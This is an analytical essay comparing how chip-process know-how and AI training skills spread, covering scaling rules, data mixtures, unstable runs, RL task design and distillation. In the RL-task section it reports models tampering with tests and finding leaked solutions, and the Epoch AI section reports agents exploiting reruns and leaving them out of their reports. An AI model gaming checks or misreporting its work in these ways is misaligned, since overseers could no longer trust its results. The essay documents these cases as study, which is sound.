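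Licences for newer processes are rarer. In 2014 GlobalFoundries had trouble with its own 14 nm process and licensed Samsung's, which was then one of the most advanced. Samsung wanted customers to have a second factory that could make the same chips. The two companies matched their fabs closely enough to allow this, and GlobalFoundries later developed the licensed process into the 12 nm process used for the Occamy research chip. A willing owner can evidently transfer even a very new process to another company with a capable fab.

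Japan is trying this at the leading edge. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with government support, licensed 2 nm technology from IBM and sent well over a hundred engineers to work with IBM's researchers in Albany, New York. It has EUV machines, showed working transistors in July 2025, and plans volume production for 2027. But IBM developed the process in a research fab and doesn't mass-produce chips, so Rapidus has to learn by itself how to get a good yield at high volume.

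Building a fab is still expensive even when it uses an older process. The Indian fab has a budget of about $11 billion for 50,000 wafers a month, and the government agreed to pay a large part of that. Tata could buy the know-how from Powerchip, but without the subsidy it would have had to pay the fab's full cost while competing against fabs whose owners had finished paying for their machines years ago.

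## Which AI training skills meet the conditions that chip design met

Whether a skill spread in the chip industry seems to have depended less on whether people could put it into words than on how quickly they could find out whether they were right, and who would benefit if they wrote the answer down. Five conditions seem to have helped turn chip design into rules and tools:

- Software can check whether an attempt succeeded, as a timing program does when it calculates slack.
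- A trial is cheap and fast. Software can score a small layout in minutes, but a wafer takes months to finish.
- The interface is stable. Designers still send layouts to the fab in a format from 1978.
- Results depend little on local circumstances. A logic gate behaves much the same in any digital circuit, whereas Intel had to copy the bends in its pipes.
- Someone gains by publishing the tool, as a foundry does when one kit serves all its customers.

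This list is inferred from the history of one industry, with the outcome already known, so we can't tell from it which conditions were necessary. It does fit the two parts of chip design that engineers have been slower to automate: verification, which lacks a complete automatic check, and analog design, where circuits depend heavily on their surroundings.

### What a trial costs

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Engineers call its average error the loss. They measure the model's size by its number of parameters, another name for its weights. A standard estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

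C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is 100,000 times as many.

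Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, reports in its guide *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that its 1-billion-parameter test model processed 42,000 tokens a second on each GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. At that speed, eight GPUs finish the small run in under 17 hours. The large run would take 10,000 of the same GPUs about 55 days, if they worked equally efficiently. A team can compare 20 learning rates in small runs with 0.02% of the computation that the large run needs, but nobody would repeat the large run 20 times to compare them.

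Researchers can test an effect that shows up in small runs repeatedly until they have a rule, while learning about an effect that appears only at full scale resembles yield learning in a fab.

### Seven skills against five conditions

In AI training, the interface may be a software library, a file of settings or a list of data sources. The table entries are judgements of degree.

| Skill | Automatic check | Cheap trials | Stable interface | Little local dependence | Gain from publishing | Prospect of becoming common property |
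|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making hardware run efficiently | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | good |
| Recovering from failures | yes | mostly | partly | partly | yes | good |
| Choosing settings from small runs | yes | yes | partly | mostly | yes | good |
| Selecting and mixing data | partly | partly | no | no | rarely | mixed |
| Diagnosing an unstable run | partly | no | partly | partly | partly | slow, one fault at a time |
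| Designing reinforcement-learning tasks and rewards | partly | partly | partly | no | partly | good where tests exist, otherwise poor |
| Choosing research directions | no | no | no | no | rarely | poor |

### Speed and breakdowns

Engineers judge how well a training run uses its hardware by comparing the useful arithmetic the chips do with their theoretical maximum. A training step takes seconds, so engineers soon know whether a change has helped. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report of more than 100 pages on a model the company trained from scratch, describes this work across several designs.

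The first model design that Microsoft trained on Nvidia's GB200 chips initially ran at 18% of the chips' theoretical speed. One routine was using only 10% of the available memory bandwidth. Engineers rewrote it to use about 80%, which made the whole run 3% faster. Three other changes made training 10%, 6% and 3% faster. Together, the four changes made training about 24% faster, raising it to 22% of the theoretical speed. A later design used twice as many GPUs and more than twice as many "experts", the sub-networks that share the work in this type of model. It ran at 16% of the theoretical speed, and the engineers had to find new improvements to reach 20%.

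Engineers can measure results clearly and each trial takes few resources, but they have to redo some of the work for each new chip or model design. Public software then replaces much of that work. Microsoft's engineers wrote their own routine for attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, because the free library FlashAttention ran poorly on the new chips in the mode they needed. They switched to a later version of the library when it ran 1.14 times as fast as their routine.

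Companies also have good reasons to publish in this area. Nvidia gives away training software, which makes its chips more attractive. Hugging Face wrote a free manual on efficient training, based on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*.

Recovering from failures is similar. With thousands of GPUs, machines often break down, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model and the state of the run. After a failure, other software has to find the broken machine, replace it and reload the checkpoint. Engineers can score the result by the share of time the run spends making progress. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, so the job lost less than three days to failures.

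Microsoft AI also has a strict test of whether a restart worked. It gave up some speed to make its training exactly repeatable, so the steps repeated after a restart must give the same losses as before. Engineers can rehearse many failures by switching off a machine, although some faults probably appear only in very large clusters. The details also depend on the data centre, since Microsoft's method relies on fast on-site storage.

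The tools need to change when training changes. In reinforcement learning, different groups of GPUs do different jobs, and *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that recovers each group separately. In a test with very frequent failures, the system kept a small model's run productive 80% of the time, clearly better than ByteDance's system, which had appeared only three months earlier.

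### Rules for scaling up

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low wastes computing power. The best value changes with the size of the model and the length of the run. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) says that searching for it directly over trillions of tokens would take too much computing power even with small models, so its method finds the best value in short, small runs and extrapolates. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) gives rules for adjusting the learning rate and similar settings when almost any dimension of the run changes.

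Some of these rules are as compact as lambda. Marin is an open research project that publishes its code, data and training logs. The public description of one of its small models, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, gives the constants for its learning rate, including the correction for longer runs:

(2.5 billion ÷ number of training tokens)^0.3

When the number of tokens increases tenfold, the rule multiplies the learning rate by 0.1^0.3, or about one half. Someone can use it without knowing why the exponent is 0.3.

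Marin has tested its rules by publishing forecasts before it had the results. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters and that the finished model had a lower loss. The forecast is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards because the team could not adjust it to suit the outcome.

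However, a team still learns something from the start of a large run that its small runs didn't reveal. For a later Marin model with about 535 billion parameters, *Meta Models* (2026) combined records of four smaller runs with readings from the first 3.84% of the large one. The gain in accuracy came from the early readings. With only the smaller runs, the method's average error was 0.079.

Each team also has to make some choices for itself. *Let's Scale Step by Step* leaves out the batch size, the amount of data in each training step, because teams choose it to suit their hardware.

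### A data mixture that stopped winning

A training team has to decide how much of its data should be code, mathematics, web pages and so on. In one common method, the team trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a formula to the results, and uses the mixture the formula predicts will be best. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) states the assumption behind this method, that a mixture that does relatively well in a small model will also do so in a large one.

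Microsoft AI found a case where this was wrong. It compared a mixture rich in science and mathematics with one that was about half code. In models with 5 billion active parameters (those used for any single token), the science-rich mixture gave better results on a science test. Microsoft then trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each. The science-rich mixture led at first, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it about midway and finished ahead, even on science.

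Microsoft attributes the result to two sources that had good scientific content but many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8% of the science-rich mixture and 0.3% of the other. Such sources help a small model, but a larger one seems to run out of new things to learn from them. Few teams could have discovered this, because each of the two large runs took about 2.8 × 10^24 operations by the formula for C, equivalent to 23,000 runs of the 1-billion-parameter example.

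Small experiments can mislead even about other small models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters on a dataset and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset produced the better model at one learning rate, and the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. When they trained the small models with a learning rate far below the usual one, the ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models of 1 billion parameters.

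This is a good example of a judgement becoming a rule, but the rule has limits. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 1 billion parameters. The reversal at Microsoft appeared in much larger models after trillions of tokens, and a short run with a tiny learning rate probably wouldn't reveal that a source is nearly exhausted. Other studies also find that scale matters. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best share of factual knowledge rises with model size, while the shares of mathematics and code fall. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that very small trials become inaccurate for mathematics and code, and that many teams use mid-sized models instead, which many research institutes can't afford.

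A data mixture is also hard to pass on to another team, although it is only a list of percentages. When Microsoft finds the same text in two datasets, it keeps the copy in the dataset it ranks higher, so changing one dataset can remove text from another. "15% web text" also refers to different data at a company with other sources and filters.

### The run that became unstable at 32 billion parameters

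The Marin team trained a model with 8 billion parameters without serious trouble, then used much the same recipe for one with 32 billion. The larger model's loss kept spiking and recovering. According to the team's account of the run, they asked people outside the team for advice. Some said the run was doomed, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable.

The team first limited the size of the training steps and skipped suspicious ones. According to Marin's log from the time, nothing seemed to make a huge difference. After 80,000 steps and 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes had become unavoidable. The team rebuilt part of the training state and restarted, which helped for a few thousand steps. It then tried a different optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, but that failed too.

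Finally, the team added QK-Norm, which rescales some of the numbers inside the attention mechanism so they can't grow too large. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

This episode resembles the search for the cause of a yield problem. Everyone could see the fault, but the symptoms fitted several causes, and small runs could not show which was responsible. A trial run with 70 billion parameters had also been stable, so a rule based on size would have failed too. The team still isn't sure that QK-Norm was necessary, because Meta seems to have trained larger Llama models without it. By then the run had used about as much computing power as 4,300 of the small example runs.

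Marin's work was easier than a process engineer's in one respect, because Marin could start several treatments from exact copies of the same checkpoint. This removes much of the noise that affects experiments in a fab.

Later faults took a different kind of investigation. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on a well-known test of school mathematics. The team found that some of the test questions had leaked into its training data. Leaked questions normally raise a score, but these were in a different format, and the model had apparently adapted to that format. In another case, the training loss shifted suddenly while the loss on separate test data did not. The cause was a poor shuffling method that had put similar documents close together.

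Each fix was easy to describe once somebody had found it, but knowing where to look is harder to explain. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, part of an open engineering handbook, compares loss curves to heartbeats and says that people develop an intuition after studying many of them. It also says that its explanations are often educated guesses. Polanyi's medical students learned to recognise diseases in much the same way, but in AI training even the teachers often don't know what causes a pattern in the loss curve.

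### Tasks that a model can cheat on

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Designing these tasks is partly data processing. Microsoft AI started with 102 million proposed changes to public software projects and kept 4.87 million that suited its purpose and had a written description of the problem. For each, an AI agent tried to rebuild the program as it was before the change, so that the model could attempt the repair. The reward was based on tests that had failed before the original change and passed after it. About 5% of the 4.87 million, or 265,617 tasks, passed all the checks.

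The tests automated the reward, but models could still cheat. Models found the original solution on the internet or in the project's stored history, and some tampered with the tests. Microsoft cut or restricted network access, deleted the later history, and restored the test files before scoring. Other ways to cheat remained, so Microsoft also used a language model to watch for them and had people review the cases the model flagged. Anyone can now copy these precautions, but somebody will have to notice the next trick before anyone can guard against it.

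A good task for one model may also be useless for another. Microsoft's method makes up to 128 attempts at a task and compares each reward with the average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing. Microsoft therefore trained only on tasks that the current model solved between 10% and 80% of the time, and that set changes as the model improves.

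The same dependence affects published recipes. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* describes applying one to a Marin model with 25 billion parameters. The recipe set the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, to 1.0. Above about 0.5, this weaker model produced almost no useful reward signal on hard mathematics. At 0.5, its average reward in training rose from about 4% to 29%. The recipe did transfer, but someone had to identify temperature as the setting to change.

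Microsoft relied on AI judges and reward models to assess qualities such as helpfulness and tact, which no test can verify. The automatic check is then only as reliable as the judge, and someone has to decide whether the judge is right.

### Deciding what to try

Part of research has become routine. Microsoft AI measures each proposed change by its "efficiency gain", the number of operations the old design needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the new design needs. If the old design needs 1.3 × 10^21 operations and the new one needs 1.0 × 10^21, the gain is 1.3. Because many improvements fade as models grow, Microsoft repeats the comparison at several model sizes and looks for changes whose gain persists.

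The better design can depend on whether a company counts operations or training time. Microsoft measured a gain of 1.03 for one alternative arrangement of the experts when it counted operations, but only 0.82 when it counted training time on its own hardware and software. A company with different software might reasonably choose that arrangement.

This rule ranks ideas that somebody has already had, but it doesn't help decide which ones belong in the queue, and there are far more possible experiments than any budget could cover. Hugging Face ran more than 100 comparison experiments for a single 3-billion-parameter model. It advises teams to learn what is worth testing, because even a perfect experiment wastes computing power if the choice it tests is irrelevant. Its advice to ask first whether a change would help the intended use or improve the training is sensible, but most ideas would pass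 that test.

Failures are also hard to interpret. When Marin switched to the optimizer Muon, the run eventually got worse and the team abandoned the attempt, noting that they had probably not had enough time to tune the settings. The Chinese lab Moonshot trained its much larger Kimi K2 model with a variant of Muon. A researcher who had seen only Marin's attempt might have abandoned a useful research direction. Testing a direction fairly can take months of tuning, and a lab that believes it has found a good one has little reason to tell its competitors. AI agents may eventually make some of these choices, but that would not by itself make the skill public.

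### Are the hard skills becoming rules too?

The case that some AI training skills meet these conditions starts with QK-Norm. Marin adopted the technique only after weeks of work and several failed repairs. Microsoft AI built the same kind of normalisation into its model from the start. The loss spiked a few times early on but recovered, and nobody had to intervene during 30 trillion tokens of training. A single design decision can spare later teams a very difficult diagnosis.

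Engineers may get an automatic check to help them diagnose training problems. *Scaling with Collapse* finds that the loss curves of models of different sizes match after a simple rescaling if each model has the right settings. If a large run departs from the curve of the smaller ones, engineers have a warning that something is wrong, but they still have to find the cause.

Data selection is moving in the same direction. After the reversal, Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models, compared mixtures at more than one size, and tested the most promising candidates with 2.8 times as much computing power. This time, the best mixture still ranked first in the larger test. The company could use what it learned from the reversal, which was very expensive, to develop a procedure that costs much less.

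Open projects have also begun to publish their failures. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* gives a link to the data and a short conclusion for each experiment it lists. In its account of its 8-billion-parameter model, Marin admits that it started without fully knowing the best recipe. One person kept the 32-billion-parameter run going on most days, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3.

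Marin's model averaged 65.2 over 19 tests, compared with 65.1 for Google's slightly smaller Gemma 3 and 68.1 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 of the same size. But it scored only 15 on a hard mathematics test where Qwen scored 36. One person could keep the run going partly because others had built the software, chosen the recipe and given advice when it went wrong. All this is good evidence that the skill of training older kinds of model spreads quickly, much as an older chip process does. It is weaker evidence about the newest models, since Llama 3 dates from 2024.

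Cheaper computing power helps in a way that has no equivalent in a fab. As GPUs improve, a run that only a few companies could once afford becomes a routine experiment, and faults that used to appear only at full scale become cheap to study. But the frontier labs move on to larger runs, so they keep finding faults that nobody has studied yet.

### What published recipes leave out

Microsoft AI's report contains far more detail than a fab would disclose about a current process. It gives the number of layers, the learning rate, the share of each kind of data and how many times the model trained on each kind (an average of 5.28 times for mathematics, for example). The report also describes several things that went wrong.

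The report does not name all the datasets or their suppliers, partly for competitive reasons. Microsoft chose its mixture using nearly 40 tests, with coding counting for half of the total score, but many of those tests are private. A rival could build a model with the same structure and train it on 54.6% code, but it would have to find its own code and decide for itself which code was good. In that respect, the report resembles SkyWater's notes on its design rules.

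Failed experiments are another gap. Hugging Face argues that research reports show only what worked and make every decision look obvious in hindsight. Experiments and debugging for its 3-billion-parameter model took 161,280 GPU hours, 58% of the 276,480 used for the main run. Some of those hours went to a problem that forced the team to restart after a trillion tokens. A report that describes only the final run leaves out most of what the team learned from those hours, just as the documents that accompanied new chip processes left out the failed attempts.

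Tunstall goes further in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, saying that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. He works at Hugging Face, and the summary of his lecture repeats parts of the playbook's introduction almost word for word, so the two count as one opinion. The company also has a reason to stress the gap, since it offers guides to fill it. But Marin's records support his claim. An ordinary paper might have covered Marin's long struggle with the spikes in one line, by mentioning that the model used QK-Norm.

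That line would be enough for many readers, who could avoid the fault without knowing how Marin found the fix, just as designers can follow a spacing rule without knowing about punch-through. The missing history matters more to a team about to run into a fault that nobody has described. But most of that history is not tacit in Polanyi's sense, because Hugging Face and Marin wrote theirs down once they decided it was worth the effort.

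A competitor can rediscover a good learning rate in an afternoon of small runs, but it can't use them to reconstruct missing data such as Microsoft's 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics. If published recipes leave a lab with a lasting advantage, it probably lies less in the settings than in the lab's datasets, private tests and collection of tasks, all of which it could hand over on a disk.

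## Where the comparison between chips and AI training fails

Whether chips are a good guide to AI depends on what in AI corresponds to the fab. It could be the lab that trains a base model, the company that runs the computing cluster, or the researchers who develop the next training method. Each choice leads to a different conclusion about which skills will spread.

### Three candidates for the fab

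A base model is a general model that other companies adapt, usually by training it further on their own examples. If the lab that trains it is like the fab, a few labs will keep the skill of pretraining, the long first run on general text, and thousands of companies will learn to adapt the result. Von Hippel's argument about *n* customers supports this division. A lab's knowledge of pretraining is useful to all its customers, but a hospital's knowledge of its own records is useful only to that hospital, so it is cheaper for the hospital to do the adapting. The base model is then like a gate array that each customer finishes.

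The comparison is weak partly because an AI lab gets less repeat business than a foundry. A fabless company needs new wafers for as long as it sells chips. A company that has downloaded a base model's weights can make as many copies as it likes, and needs the lab again only when it wants a better model. Pretraining also seems easier to learn than running an advanced fab, if Hugging Face is right that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3.

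The cluster operator looks more like a fab from the outside. It owns machines that cost billions of dollars, has to keep them busy, and can serve many customers. The frontier labs would then be the fabless companies. Anthropic, for example, trains its models largely on machines that Amazon and Google operate. In that case, even if everyone knew every training skill, there would still be few frontier models, because few companies could pay for the machines.

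A foundry is responsible for its yield, but a cluster operator is not responsible for whether a model trains well. When Marin's 32-billion-parameter model became unstable while training on Google's chips, Marin's own team had to find a remedy. The loss spikes would have occurred even if Google had run its machines perfectly.

The research group resembles the engineers who develop a new process before any factory runs it. It has no customers and issues no design kit. Its methods may become widely known within a few years, and it stays ahead only by finding new ones. Its rivals lack mainly knowledge that nobody outside the group has discovered yet, as with Intel's 10 nm process. This comparison seems to fit the frontier labs best.

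| What plays the part of the fab | What spreads | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model lab | adapting models to particular jobs | pretraining |
| Cluster operator | all the training skills | machines, electricity and money |
| Research group | methods a few years old | whatever the group found recently |

### Model foundries

In *Towards Dedicated Model Foundries*, an essay for the investment firm Variant, Fox and Barabander propose base-model foundries modelled on TSMC. They argue that a good architecture needs research talent, pretraining needs capital, and post-training (the later stages that fit a model for particular work) needs experts in that work. Frontier labs have the talent and the capital, but most of the experts work for the labs' customers. The labs therefore pay professionals by the hour to simulate their jobs and send engineers to learn how customers operate.

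A model foundry would instead train a model on a customer's data and license the result only to that customer. It would own the training process and perhaps the base model, but would not sell products that compete with the customer's. Fox and Barabander say that Applied Compute, Thinking Machines and Prime Intellect already post-train open models as a service.

When Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025, it described a service in which the customer writes a training program on an ordinary computer and calls a handful of functions. One function computes how the weights should change in response to a batch of examples, another applies the change, and others produce text from the model or save its state. Thinking Machines runs these operations on its own cluster and handles scheduling and recovery from failures. The service trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base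 model unchanged, so several customers can share the same machines, much as the student designs of 1979 shared silicon.

This is a real interface, and a customer can use it without knowing how to run a cluster. But the base models it offered at launch came from Alibaba and Meta, which had released the weights for their own reasons. A chip foundry would be vulnerable if it depended on competitors to give it their processes. Fox and Barabander hope that foundries will eventually earn enough to train their own base models, as TSMC used its customers' orders to pay for better processes. They admit they don't know whether there is enough demand to close a gap of billions of dollars.

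They raise another doubt that seems more serious. A model can also learn about a company by reading its documents during the task, without any change to its weights. If that is good enough for most jobs, companies will keep renting finished models, and a foundry will have little to make.

### Perfect copies

A new Intel factory once needed about a year to match the yields of the original line, but making an exact copy of a training program takes minutes. Stolen weights are also a finished product, unlike a stolen chipmaking recipe, which still requires a fab.

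The best reply is that a training program depends on the hardware, software and data around it. Microsoft's engineers had to rewrite routines for new chips, and their restart method relied on fast storage in the same data centre. A program may also call a company's internal software and read datasets that exist only there.

That reply works better for data than for clusters. Suppose a copied program reaches 16% of the chips' theoretical speed on a new cluster, where the original reached 20%. The run takes 25% longer and costs more, but it should produce much the same model, whereas a fab with slightly miscalibrated machines may produce chips that don't work at all. Missing data does change the model, and engineering on the cluster can't replace it. So the ease of copying is a real difference between chips and AI training, and it makes a lab's datasets worth guarding at least as closely as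 its code.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

TSMC won customers partly because it sold no chips of its own, but frontier labs sell finished products as well as access to their models. Fox and Barabander give the example of Cursor, a code editor that relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and then had to compete with both companies' coding agents. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to its models for Windsurf, another code editor, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy it.

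Customers can buy from a supplier that is also a rival. Samsung made Apple's phone processors for years while the two companies sold competing phones and fought each other in court. Changing suppliers is also easier in AI. A company that rents a model can often switch to another within days, while moving a chip design to a different foundry means redoing much of the layout.

But this applies mainly to companies that rent a model as it is. A company that has spent months training a closed model on its own data usually can't take the weights elsewhere, so it has more reason to want a neutral supplier or an open model. In March 2026 Cursor released a coding model built by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Published weights can partly substitute for a neutral foundry, because the company that published them can't take them back.

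### What the product gives away

An engineer who cuts open a chip can measure its transistors and identify many of its materials, but can't see the gas flows, the temperatures or the failed experiments behind them. A model reveals more, because engineers can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed that training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs can work better than repeating the kind of training that produced the larger model. It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large reasoning model R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved 47%.

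Buying training examples from a teacher model is also cheap. If each example has 5,000 tokens and the teacher's owner charges $15 per million tokens, 800,000 examples cost $60,000. The large labs forbid customers to train competing models on these outputs, but the rule is hard to enforce. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

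Still, distillation passes on a model's abilities but not the knowledge of how to train it. The student's owner learns nothing about the data mixture, the learning rate or the repairs that kept the original run going, and will need another teacher for the next generation. Distillation is therefore closer to copying a chip's layout than to copying a manufacturing process. Competitors used to photograph chips layer by layer and reproduce them, and Congress passed a law against this in 1984. Unlike chipmakers, model owners can also make copying harder by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning and showing customers only a summary.

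Distillation probably helps rivals narrow a lab's lead more than it helps them overtake the lab. But that may be enough for anyone who only wants a capable model, in which case the lab's training skill protects it less than TSMC's skill protects TSMC.

### Methods that keep changing

AI training has hardly had time to settle on a standard as lasting as the chip industry's layout format. Reinforcement learning on long tasks became a large part of training only in the mid-2020s, and it disrupted methods that had worked for pretraining, including how clusters recover from failures. If methods change every year, people may never finish writing the interface.

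An interface can keep working after such changes if, like the lambda rules, it leaves out the parts that change. Tinker's functions work for both imitation of examples and reinforcement learning, since both compute an adjustment to the weights and then apply it. A new way of scoring answers would not need a new function, though a method that did not train on batches of examples might.

The familiar drawback is that customers give up some freedom. Tinker users can't change the base model's architecture or its pretraining data, two things frontier researchers want to change. Stable interfaces will therefore probably form around adapting and running models, and much later, if at all, around research into new methods.

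### Can agents learn what nobody wrote down?

All these comparisons assume that the unwritten skill belongs to people. AI agents could change that, because a model can acquire a skill by practising against a reward, without anyone explaining it, much as Polanyi's cyclist learns to balance. This requires a way to check whether the model has succeeded.

AI now does much of the routine work in the labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also said people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. But that percentage is a poor measure of how much human judgement matters, because a few decisions may determine whether the rest are worth anything.

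Two experiments tested that judgement directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, cut them off from the internet, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for about 16 days. The goal was to beat a strong existing method, and the models had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

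On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training and removing gains that broke the rules of the task. Even that seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Bohn's process engineers had trouble telling luck from improvement in noisy data, but both models deliberately exploited luck by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their notes show they knew this would inflate the result, yet Fable 5's report barely mentioned the reruns and Sol's left them out.

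Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, so they could no longer be used to test whether a model would invent the method. They instead tested whether a published description is enough to reproduce it. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the best score, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build it, got several bad results and gave up. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but that model did not match the original either. These results resemble the TEA laser case, in which laboratories that had only the articles could not build a working laser.

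The resemblance between chips and AI training may be misleading. People might have succeeded with the same paper, and Epoch AI has tested only one method so far. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so if those limits applied during the test, Anthropic's own staff may have had a more capable model.

The other experiment used questions with no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables has changed in character. An agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of GPUs to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers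 who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished documents. Humans helped only with matters such as a bug in the software that ran the agent and an extended deadline. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the research was poor. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

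The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They had AI reviewers that pointed out many of the faults the human experts later named, and across about fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, and treated a fatal flaw in the data much like a minor complaint about wording.

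The criticisms were all in writing, so the missing skill was largely knowing which ones mattered and when to start again.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same question in their own way. Still, given the reviewers' quoted comments, it is hard to believe that a blind reviewer would have accepted either paper. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and it failed in mostly the same ways, except that it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. The study is weaker evidence about later models, because AI has been improving fast.

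METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that agents make more than a little difference to a frontier lab, even if they are this weak at research. METR, an independent evaluator, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

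METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

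These results are compatible with the two experiments. The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life". Agents can greatly speed up a lab by doing the work that software can check, while people still make most of the important decisions. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, the skill that agents lack may not hold them back much.

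Mathematics shows how far a model can go without expert instructions. Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis began with a prompt from an employee who was not a mathematician and who left the mathematical choices to the model. *Q* (2026), a note on how far AI has accelerated discovery, cautions that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. But the model still had to make the mathematical choices in between, and nobody had written them down for it. A program can check a finished proof, but training researchers have no comparable way to check whether a direction is worth another month.

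Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could help train agents, which would practise against its verdicts. They can't tell whether their own reviewers were reliable, because both papers under review were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. If somebody does build a reliable one, models may learn the skill of judging research without anyone turning it into a set of rules. The skill would still be unwritten in Polanyi's sense, although it would be stored in a file, as part of the model's weights.

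### Protecting a lab's insights

Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's report before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, including measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power each used, and forecasts for a future model. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks.

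The redactions suggest that Anthropic considers some of its most valuable knowledge to be facts that fit in a table. A rival who learns that a method's advantage persists at large scale can adopt it without trying the alternatives that failed. A researcher's intuition about loss curves doesn't need to be redacted, because a reader could not acquire it from a report.

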